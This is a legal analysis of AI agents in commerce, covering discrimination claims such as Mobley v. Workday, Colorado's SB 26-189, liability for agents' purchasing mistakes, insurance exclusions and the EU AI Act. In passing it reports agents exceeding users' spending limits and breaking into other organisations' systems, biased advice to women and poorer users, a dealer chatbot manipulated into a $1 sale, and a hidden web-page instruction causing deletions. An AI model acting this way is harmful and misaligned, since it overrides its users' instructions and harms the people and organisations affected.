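| Jobs | Ethnicity, sex, religion, disability, age, sexual orientation | Race, sex, religion, national origin, disability, age from 40 |
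| Credit | Ethnicity and sex; since November 2026 also others such as age, disability and property | Race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance |
| Housing | Ethnicity and sex | Race, sex, religion, national origin, disability, having children |
| Insurance | Ethnicity and sex | Mostly a matter for the states |
| Ordinary purchases | Ethnicity and sex | Mainly intentional race discrimination, and disability |

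In the listed fields, the law can apply to a recommendation as well as a final decision. In 2022 Meta settled a US government claim that its algorithms had discriminated in choosing which users saw housing advertisements. The government did not have to show that Meta had refused anyone a home.

In ordinary shopping, a customer may have no federal claim in the United States if an agent guesses from her name that she is a woman and recommends a worse television. Some states would help her, such as California, which bans discrimination by all kinds of businesses, although she would generally have to show that it was intentional. In the EU, the directive on sex discrimination in goods and services would be a better basis for a complaint, but it excludes the content of advertising, and the company might argue that its recommendation is advertising.

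### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case on whether an AI vendor can itself be liable for discrimination is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He sued Workday in a federal court in California in February 2023, alleging that its tools disadvantaged applicants by race, age and disability.

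American employment law mostly binds employers, which Workday was not, but it also covers an employer's "agent", in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claims against Workday to go ahead on that basis, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) recounts. According to the complaint, employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants, which their own staff used to do. By contrast, a company that only sells spreadsheets to a recruiter has not taken over any part of the decision.

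Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a wish to avoid liability loopholes. Without vendor liability, an employer could say it did not know how the software ranked people, and the vendor could say it never hired anyone. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley's argument.

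Lin went further on 22 June 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, published by the law firm Duane Morris. She rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable under California law where its customers were not, because under that law a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. She also let applicants from other states rely on California law, since they alleged that Workday's operations in California produced the scores and rejections. One of them, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that software can infer illness from gaps in employment and periods of medical leave. Lin allowed that claim but dismissed one about Asian American applicants because it went beyond the changes she had permitted to the complaint.

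The age claim may be the most vulnerable. The trade publication HR Dive reports that Workday argues federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and that two federal appeals courts have read the law the same way. Judge Lin has allowed the claim, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still reject the claim.

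No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. A hearing on the class action is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*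 (2026).

It matters a lot whether the applicants can sue as a group, because statistical bias shows up over thousands of decisions and a single applicant can seldom afford to prove it. If each customer's settings count as a separate practice, the applicants may have to bring many small cases with much weaker evidence. A provider whose refund agent runs in thousands of shops could likewise argue that each shop's settings are a separate practice.

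A win for Mobley would not automatically apply to that provider, because his claims rest on employment laws that cover an employer's agents. But vendors have faced similar claims over housing. In 2024 SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, agreed to pay about $2.3 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a claim that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters who used housing vouchers.

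### The change in federal policy

The EEOC is unlikely to give future plaintiffs like Mobley the same support. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the guidance on AI hiring tools that the EEOC had cited in Mobley's favour was later deleted. In September 2025 the EEOC moved to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints, and in November the federal consumer finance regulator proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on credit.

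Supporters of the new policy say that liability for unequal results pushes companies to balance those results by race, which they consider discrimination in itself. Defenders of disparate-impact liability answer that a company can justify unequal results by showing that it needs the practice that causes them. They add that without this liability, no one could challenge a biased system unless the bias was intentional.

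The order did not repeal any statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015, so private claimants can still rely on it. But they no longer have the help of an agency that could demand a company's records before anyone filed a lawsuit, a serious loss when the evidence of bias is in an employer's or software vendor's records.

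### What Colorado repealed and what it kept

Colorado had tried to prevent discrimination before it led to lawsuits. Its 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about people. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), an article by the privacy group EPIC.

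The act never took effect. In August 2025 Colorado postponed its start from February to June 2026, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. The AI company xAI then sued to block it. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that xAI called the act too vague and said it violated free speech by requiring outputs that matched the state's preferred views. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined the case and turned the objection to disparate impact into a constitutional one, arguing that a duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination violated the guarantee of equal protection.

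On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and does not require risk programmes or impact assessments.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a company to give notice when an automated tool will materially influence a decision about someone's job, education, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential government services. If the decision goes against that person, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses and known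 limits, and both must keep records for at least three years.

The new law also addresses the question in *Mobley*. Developers and deployers can both be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, each in proportion to its fault. A developer is not liable if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer neither intended nor marketed. A contract generally cannot make one company pay for the other's discrimination. A rejected applicant still has to prove that discrimination occurred, and Colorado no longer requires the assessments that might have recorded it.

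Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature estimated that implementing the law would take work equal to 40% of one full-time job in the first year.

Enforcement may also start late. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this statement does not bind the office and that companies cannot rely on it when planning. Chambers reports that the attorney general has also agreed not to enforce either the old act or its replacement until a court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI must file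 within 28 days of the final rules. The National Law Review considers many of xAI's claims moot because the new law omits the duties xAI challenged.

For shopping agents, the law's exclusions matter more than its duties. It does not count advertising, marketing, "differentiated product recommendations", search or customer service triage as consequential decisions. A difference in price counts only if it is likely to limit someone's access to one of the listed fields. The law therefore covers a bank's agent that decides who gets a loan, but not a shop's agent that recommends worse televisions to women.

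California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and cover a similar list of fields. The rules give people stronger rights, usually by requiring a business to offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But they apply only to larger businesses and data companies, and only when a system replaces human judgement. Neither state's list includes ordinary purchases.

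### Biases that break no rule

Some biases that researchers have measured favour companies that did not pay for them. A model that names Samsung in nearly every answer about smartphones may have learned this from its training data. Samsung has bought no placement and has no connection to disclose. The model's developer is not favouring its own product, so the ban on self-preferencing would not apply even if the developer were a gatekeeper. Competition law generally applies only when there is a dominant company or an agreement between companies, and here there may be neither. An EU marketplace that used the model would have to describe its main ranking criteria, but it could not list a preference it did not know about.

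A regulator in the EU could try using the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's general ban on conduct that falls short of professional diligence and distorts consumers' decisions. The case would be stronger against a company that had found the bias in its own tests and ignored it, but this would also give companies a reason not to test for bias.

People treated differently because of their income may also have no claim under discrimination law, because income is not a protected characteristic in most of the decisions in the table. Recommending the expensive sponsored flight more often to well-off travellers, or less reputable universities to poorer students, as some models did, may therefore not break any discrimination law. A few countries go further, such as France, which protects people who are vulnerable because of their economic situation.

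Other people have a protected characteristic but face a kind of decision that discrimination law may not cover. The chatbots that advised women to ask for lower salaries were not setting anyone's pay. American employment law binds employers and those who act for them, and a chatbot advising a woman on her own salary request is neither. In the EU, she could argue that the chatbot is a service that treats women worse, but she would first have to find out what it tells men.

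Price disclosure rules do not cover biased recommendations either. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the practice of setting prices from what a company knows about each customer, because people give agents more data and trust. EU law requires traders to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated means, and a New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires a similar notice. Both concern the price of a given product. If an agent shows a wealthy customer only the expensive flight, without changing its price, neither law requires the operator to disclose this.

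## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake?

When a consumer's agent buys the wrong thing, the consumer usually bears the loss at first. The seller can normally keep the money, because it had no way of knowing what the consumer had told the agent. To recover the loss, the consumer has to claim against the company that supplied the agent, which may have tried to rule out such claims in its terms. A business whose own agent makes a mistake also usually has to compensate the customer first and then try to recover the money from its supplier. There is hardly any case law on purchases by agents built on language models, so most of these answers come from applying older rules to new facts.

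### A €420 ticket

Suppose a consumer in Germany tells an agent to book a refundable flight for at most €300. The agent books a non-refundable flight for €420 on the airline's website and pays with the consumer's stored card.

If a refundable €300 ticket was available, the mistake costs €120 when the consumer takes the flight and €420 when they have to cancel, because the €300 would have been refunded. If no suitable ticket was available, the agent should have bought nothing, and the loss is €420 minus whatever the flight is worth to the consumer.

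A human travel agent who ignored the same instructions would probably have to pay the difference. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is allowed to spend $100 on an overnight delivery but spends $150. If that exceeds the agent's authority, the agent owes the extra $50.

### Why software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty, and the principal can sue an agent who goes beyond instructions. Software cannot agree to anything and has no money to pay damages. Riedl and Desai therefore warn against equating software with a human agent, although they think agency law can still guide developers.

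Courts generally treat software as a tool and attribute its actions to the person using it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did so in 2012, in a dispute over an online flight booking. It held that the person using a computer system, not the system, makes the declaration, and that the declaration means what a human reader would reasonably understand by it.

This can leave someone who uses software worse off than someone who employs a human agent. If a human agent exceeds their authority, the principal can sometimes escape the contract, unless the principal gave the seller reason to believe that the agent had permission. If the law treats the software's click as the user's own, the user can't escape the contract on that ground and has no human agent to recover the €120 from.

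There are still good reasons to hold the user to the contract. The airline cannot see the user's private instructions, and if users could disown their agents' purchases, they could keep the bargains and cancel the rest. But users cannot inspect or repair the model, and if they always bear the loss, the provider has little reason to prevent it. The provider's incentive to prevent errors therefore depends largely on whether users can claim against it.

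The ticket is an easy case in one respect because the agent broke an explicit limit. In early 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43 including fees. Riedl and Desai point out that instructions always leave gaps. They note that during a bird flu outbreak, an agent would have to weigh a high price against not buying a staple food. A user who sets no limit would find it much harder to show that such a purchase was a mistake.

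### Does the contract bind the consumer?

Contract law in the EU is mostly national. Under the German approach, the consumer ordered the €420 ticket and the airline accepted, so there is a contract.

German law lets people avoid a contract if they declared something they did not mean to declare, for example by mistyping a figure. They must act promptly and compensate the other side for relying on the contract. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice let a shop avoid the sale of a laptop after its software had changed the price from €2,650 to €245. The consumer could argue that the agent garbled the order in the same way. That argument would be good if a software fault had changed the price limit in transmission, but weaker if the agent had compared the fares and chosen the expensive one. German law generally does not let people avoid a contract just because the reasoning behind it was bad.

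EU law gives the consumer another argument. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader must ensure that a consumer who orders online "explicitly acknowledges" the obligation to pay, usually by pressing a clearly labelled button. Otherwise the order does not bind the consumer. Most of the directive does not apply to passenger transport, but this rule does. In a 2022 case about a hotel booking, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button counted, whatever the rest of the page made clear.

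In his paper for CERRE, Busch says it is unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement or whether the consumer must confirm the order separately. The airline would reply that its button was correctly labelled and that the consumer's tool pressed it. If courts required a human to press the button, consumers could back out of any purchase an agent made without their confirmation, and sellers would have a strong reason to block agents.

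### Can the consumer withdraw?

EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that traders must now also offer a withdrawal button. If the agent had bought an expensive television, the consumer could send it back, though they might have to pay for the return.

The withdrawal right does not cover passenger transport, so it won't help with the flight. A concert ticket would fall under a separate exception for leisure services on a fixed date. These exceptions protect sellers who have kept a seat free and may not be able to resell it. They also leave travel, one of the most obvious uses for an agent, without the main remedy for a hasty purchase.

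An American consumer might be better protected. Airlines selling flights to, from or within the United States must either let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold a fare for 24 hours without payment. The rule applies to bookings made with the airline at least seven days before departure, and it would help only if the agent reported the purchase promptly.

### Was the payment authorised?

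Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

For most online card payments, the bank must check the payer's identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the approval to a specific amount and recipient. If the consumer approved a request for €420 in the bank's app, the payment was authorised, even if they barely looked at the screen.

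The case is harder if the bank let the payment through without asking the consumer. The consumer can say they agreed to €300, not €420. The bank can answer that it never saw the conversation in which the consumer gave the agent the €300 limit, and that the agent used the card details in the ordinary way. The bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the payment, and its record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. But the consumer gave the agent the card and permission to spend, so this looks less like theft than like an employee overspending on a company card.

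The directive also allows refunds of some authorised card payments when the payer did not know the exact amount in advance and the charge was unexpectedly high. Hotel and car hire bills are the usual examples. The airline's checkout page showed the exact price, though only the agent read it.

Even if the bank refunded the money, the contract would still exist, and the airline could demand €420 from the consumer directly.

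American debit card rules are less favourable to consumers. A consumer who gives someone else a card is responsible for that person's payments, even those the consumer did not allow, until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. The consumer could argue that software is not a "person" under the rule, but a court might then treat the payment as the consumer's own.

### What can the consumer claim from the agent's provider?

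The best claim is probably against the provider, because contract law compensates purely financial losses that negligence law often does not. The EU's Digital Content Directive requires digital services to match their description and have the qualities consumers can reasonably expect. It applies whether users pay money or provide personal data that the company uses for its own purposes. An agent that accepts a price limit and then exceeds it seems to fail to meet these requirements.

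But the directive's remedies cover only the service, not the ticket. The provider must fix the fault, and if it fails, the consumer can get a price reduction or end the contract. If the agent costs €20 a month, a price reduction is worth at most €20 for that month, and if the agent is free, it is worth nothing. To recover the €120, the consumer has to claim damages under national law. German law presumes that the provider was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

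Providers try to limit their liability for such mistakes in their terms. OpenAI's standard American terms, for example, have offered its services "as is" and capped its liability at $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. In the EU, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance. Typical examples include terms that inappropriately limit the consumer's rights when a company performs badly. A clause making the user responsible for everything the agent buys could fail this test.

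A careful provider could avoid the problem by how it words the contract. Courts do not review the fairness of a clearly written term that defines the main service. A provider whose contract describes an assistant that prepares orders for the user to check has promised much less than one that advertises an agent to do the shopping. That description would be less convincing if the agent could pay without asking the user.

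Few people will sue over €120, whatever the terms say. The consumer also has to prove what instruction they gave, which is easy if the app keeps the conversation and harder if they spoke to it and have no transcript.

### The new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's revised product liability law, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products that companies first supply or put to use in the EU from 9 December 2026. Agents on sale before then probably stay under the 1985 rules until the provider substantially modifies them.

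The new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly covers software. According to its recitals, this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that puts its own name on a product someone else made. A shop that sells a rented agent under its own brand could therefore be liable as the manufacturer.

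None of this helps with the ticket, because the directive compensates only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. A product is also defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and an agent that overspends is not obviously unsafe in this sense.

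The directive would matter more if an agent deleted a family's photographs while tidying their storage, or ordered an incompatible battery that started a fire. A claimant would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
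- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, an argument that may appeal to makers of unpredictable models. It cannot exclude its liability by contract. It also cannot reduce its liability because an outsider contributed to the damage, which could matter if a hidden instruction on a web page caused the agent to delete the photographs.

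Another limit is that the recitals say information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of media files or e-books. An agent that orders the wrong medicine causes harm through its operation as software. But if a chatbot recommends the wrong dose and the user follows the advice, its provider can argue that information caused the harm, as with the newspaper column on horseradish. The claimant can answer that the software generated the advice for one user, and that a program which produces dangerous advice is itself defective. The text does not settle which argument is correct.

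### Busch's diagnosis

The ticket shows why Busch thinks EU consumer law is not ready for agents. The rules are written for a person who reads the terms, consents and clicks. In his paper for CERRE, he argues that this approach fails in stages. Some agents still use a browser and click on buttons made for people. Others exchange data directly with a shop's systems, through technical standards such as the Agentic Commerce Protocol, so there is no page on which the seller can show them a clearly labelled button.

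The same problem affects rules for particular industries. EU law makes the "organiser" of a package holiday responsible for the whole trip, but if an agent combines a flight and a hotel, it may be unclear whether the agent's provider counts as the organiser. If it does, the consumer would be much better protected than someone whose agent booked only the flight.

Busch finds that EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on how to divide the loss from an agent's mistake between the consumer, the provider and the seller. He asks whether the rules on unauthorised payments and defective digital content are adequate, and recommends clarifying the existing rules before rewriting them. His paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have a commercial interest in these rules, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents.

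Courts can already attribute an agent's order to its user, as the German booking case suggests. Busch may therefore slightly overstate the problem when he lists the lack of clear rules on the validity of contracts made through agents among the most urgent gaps. It is less clear what happens when the agent gets the order wrong.

### Electronic agents in American law

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, included a rule on contracts made by software in its 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Every state except New York has adopted the act, and New York has its own law on electronic signatures.

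The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or read the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. Despite the name, UETA does not make the software a legal agent. The official commentary treats it as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. It adds that courts may have to read the definition differently if programs become able to act autonomously and learn from experience.

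An American court would therefore probably hold the consumer to the ticket, unless section 10 offers a way out. Under that section, someone who makes a mistake while dealing with *another* party's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, can undo the transaction if the site gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must notify the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

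The drafters were thinking of a human dealing with a shop's program, and in the ticket example the consumer typed the instruction correctly. The consumer could still use the tool theory to argue that if the agent's order counts as the consumer's own, so should the agent's error. Even then, the airline would probably win, because its website showed a summary and asked for confirmation before taking payment. The agent therefore had a chance to correct the error but did not use it. A seller that accepts orders directly from agents without a confirmation step would have a weaker case.

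If section 10 does not apply, the ordinary law of mistake does. American courts rarely release one party from a contract for a mistake the other party neither caused nor knew about, unless enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A €120 overpayment is unlikely to meet that standard.

### Quoine v. B2C2

*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is the leading case on what a party "knows" when programs make the contract. B2C2 traded automatically on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut its program off from outside prices, and most offers disappeared from the market. Quoine's system then treated some customers as unable to cover their loans and automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf. Almost the only offers left came from B2C2, whose program defaulted to a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked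 market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party makes a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other actually knows this. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The judges held, by four to one, that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer who had written B2C2's software, up to the time of the trades. They asked whether he had expected that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. They found that he had done neither and had set the price to protect B2C2 if its data failed,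 so the contracts stood.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, asked instead what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mance's test is easier to apply to a language model. The majority's test works for a program that follows its programmer's fixed rules, but nobody at an AI company decides in advance how an agent will respond to a particular fare. The trial judge had expressly left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

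Neither test would help the ticket buyer, because the airline's price looked normal. The case matters more when a business's agent makes an absurd offer. In 2023 a man persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. He knew the dealer did not mean it, so an ordinary court could easily refuse to enforce the deal. If his own agent had negotiated the price while he slept, he could say he knew nothing about it, and a court would have to decide whose knowledge counted.

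### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a second set of liability rules, for claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's summary, *AI liability directive*, it would have introduced a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Broadly, a claimant would have had to show that the company breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, that the breach probably influenced the system's output, and that the output caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, the hardest link for an outsider to prove.

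The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it did not foresee an agreement, and the withdrawal became official in October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Parliament's consumer protection committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary. One Liberal member said that people she had consulted knew of no case that fell outside existing law, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that businesses hoped the withdrawal would help "clean up the patchwork" of AI rules.

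Axel Voss, the centre-right member responsible for the proposal in Parliament, pointed to a different patchwork, that of 27 national liability laws. A member of his staff argued in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that the proposal would not have required companies to change how they design or build AI, because it would have applied only after harm occurred. The staff member accepted that companies would probably have needed insurance, but said that most products and services in the EU are already insured.

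Other critics wanted stricter rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for Parliament, recommends liability without fault for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports that the study describes the original proposal as worse than no legislation.

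Members of Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026, after incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, had repeatedly said that the Act was sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

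This is not a convincing answer to people who have lost money, because the AI Act does not give them a right to compensation. But the withdrawn directive would have done little for the ticket buyer either. It covered claims outside contract, left national law to decide which kinds of loss count, and limited its disclosure rules to high-risk systems. It would have been more useful to a job applicant rejected by an employer's biased software. The Liberal member's contacts were right that, for ordinary purchases, the buyer's main problem is the cost of using the law.

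### California's AB 316

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* addresses a narrower issue. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill that created the section, AB 316, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

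The ban may be less powerful than it seems, because nobody appears to have won with the defence it forbids. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no successful example, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot. Supporters of the ban replied that waiting for the courts to reject the defence could take decades.

A claimant suing in negligence still has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. California courts, like many others, usually refuse to compensate pure economic loss in negligence claims, so a ticket buyer there would need a claim in contract or under consumer law.

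Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The legislature made this explicit after the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that courts might exclude such evidence. So although a provider cannot defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously, it can still make much of the same argument by saying that it tested the agent properly and that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent did.

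The ban applies to users as well as providers. Suppose someone's agent reserves 30 hotel rooms while comparing prices and fails to cancel them. If a hotel sues, the user cannot argue in defense that the agent acted autonomously.

### Terms that shift the loss to businesses

A business that deploys an agent has fewer protections than a consumer. EU rules on unfair contract terms protect only consumers, although some countries, including Germany, also review standard terms between businesses. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees for the past year and exclude lost profits.

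Suppose a shop pays €1,000 a month for a refund agent, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. After a faulty update, the agent approves 500 refunds of €60 that customers were not entitled to. The shop loses €30,000 and can recover at most €12,000, even if the supplier admits the update caused the error. Getting the money back from customers would be unpopular, and perhaps impossible where they had relied on the approval in good faith.

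The cap is sometimes reasonable. A supplier that charges €1,000 a month cannot cover unlimited losses without raising the price, and the shop is better placed to limit the damage by requiring a person to approve large refunds. In *When AI agents and agentic AI go shopping*, the German law firm Härting similarly advises companies to consider price and quantity limits and to decide which steps need human authorisation. But small shops rarely have the bargaining power to change a large supplier's terms, and they cannot test for a fault that a future update will introduce.

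Some large companies also leave the risk with their customers. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client.

### Insurance

Businesses normally insure against mistakes, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG also filed exclusions with American regulators, but said in late 2025 that it had no plans to use them.

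An exclusion's effect depends on the policy. General liability insurance covers injury, property damage and some claims such as defamation, so an exclusion in such a policy would matter if a shop's agent falsely accused a customer of fraud. It would matter little for mistaken refunds or wrong bookings, because general liability policies do not usually cover those financial losses. A business needs professional or technology liability insurance for them, and an exclusion as broad as Berkley's could remove most of that cover.

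Most insurance works because accidents happen to different customers at different times, but thousands of businesses may run agents on the same model, and one bad update could affect them all on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could pay for a $400 million loss at one company, but not for thousands of losses from a single provider's mistake.

In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering specialised insurance for AI errors through insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays when a system performs worse than it did in the insurer's initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. It would not pay for mistakes by a refund agent that gave wrong answers 5% of the time at that assessment and still does.

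## What does the EU AI Act require of commercial agents?

The EU's AI Act requires little of an agent that shops, recommends products or answers customers, but a great deal of one that screens job applicants. The difference depends on the purpose the provider intends for the agent, not on how independently it acts. Agents that deal directly with people generally have to make clear that they are AI, and no agent may manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm. The heavier duties on accuracy, bias and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

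### A shopping agent and a hiring agent

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. This includes both an agent that buys televisions for consumers and one that searches CVs for an employer, ranks the applicants and invites the best to an interview.

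An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check. Or the provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III. That list is exhaustive and includes only some uses in each of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

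The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, such as filtering applications and evaluating candidates, but not buying a television, granting a refund or answering questions about delivery. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list's categories. Under the draft, a hiring tool is high-risk if it noticeably influences the decision, for example by drawing up a shortlist, even if it does not make the final decision.

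A provider also cannot take a hiring tool off the high-risk list just by requiring a human to review its output. So Workday would not avoid high-risk status in the EU by arguing, as it did in the Mobley case, that its customers make the decisions.

Article 6(3) exempts some tools on the list that have little influence on the outcome, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. The draft's examples include software that schedules interviews, confirms that a lawyer belongs to the bar or sorts CVs into a searchable database. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means using their personal data to evaluate or predict things such as work performance.

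An agent that does these small tasks and also ranks the applicants is not exempt. The European Commission treats linked components with a shared high-risk purpose as one system, and names agentic systems as an example. A provider therefore can't avoid the duties by splitting a hiring agent into modules that each look harmless alone.

### Where shopping comes close to the line

The draft classifies a platform's tool that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers as high-risk, because the ranking affects those people's access to work. An agent that picks a plumber for a household could therefore be high-risk, although one that picks a television is not. The draft also says that a tool for comparing tenders stays off the high-risk list if it evaluates the offers and not the people behind them. An agent that weighs three plumbers' quotes against their reviews is evaluating partly the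 offers and partly the plumbers.

The list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person can repay a loan, so a shop's agent that decides who may pay by instalments is probably high-risk. But the draft excludes loans for leisure and travel as non-essential, and it isn't clear whether a loan for a television would also be excluded.

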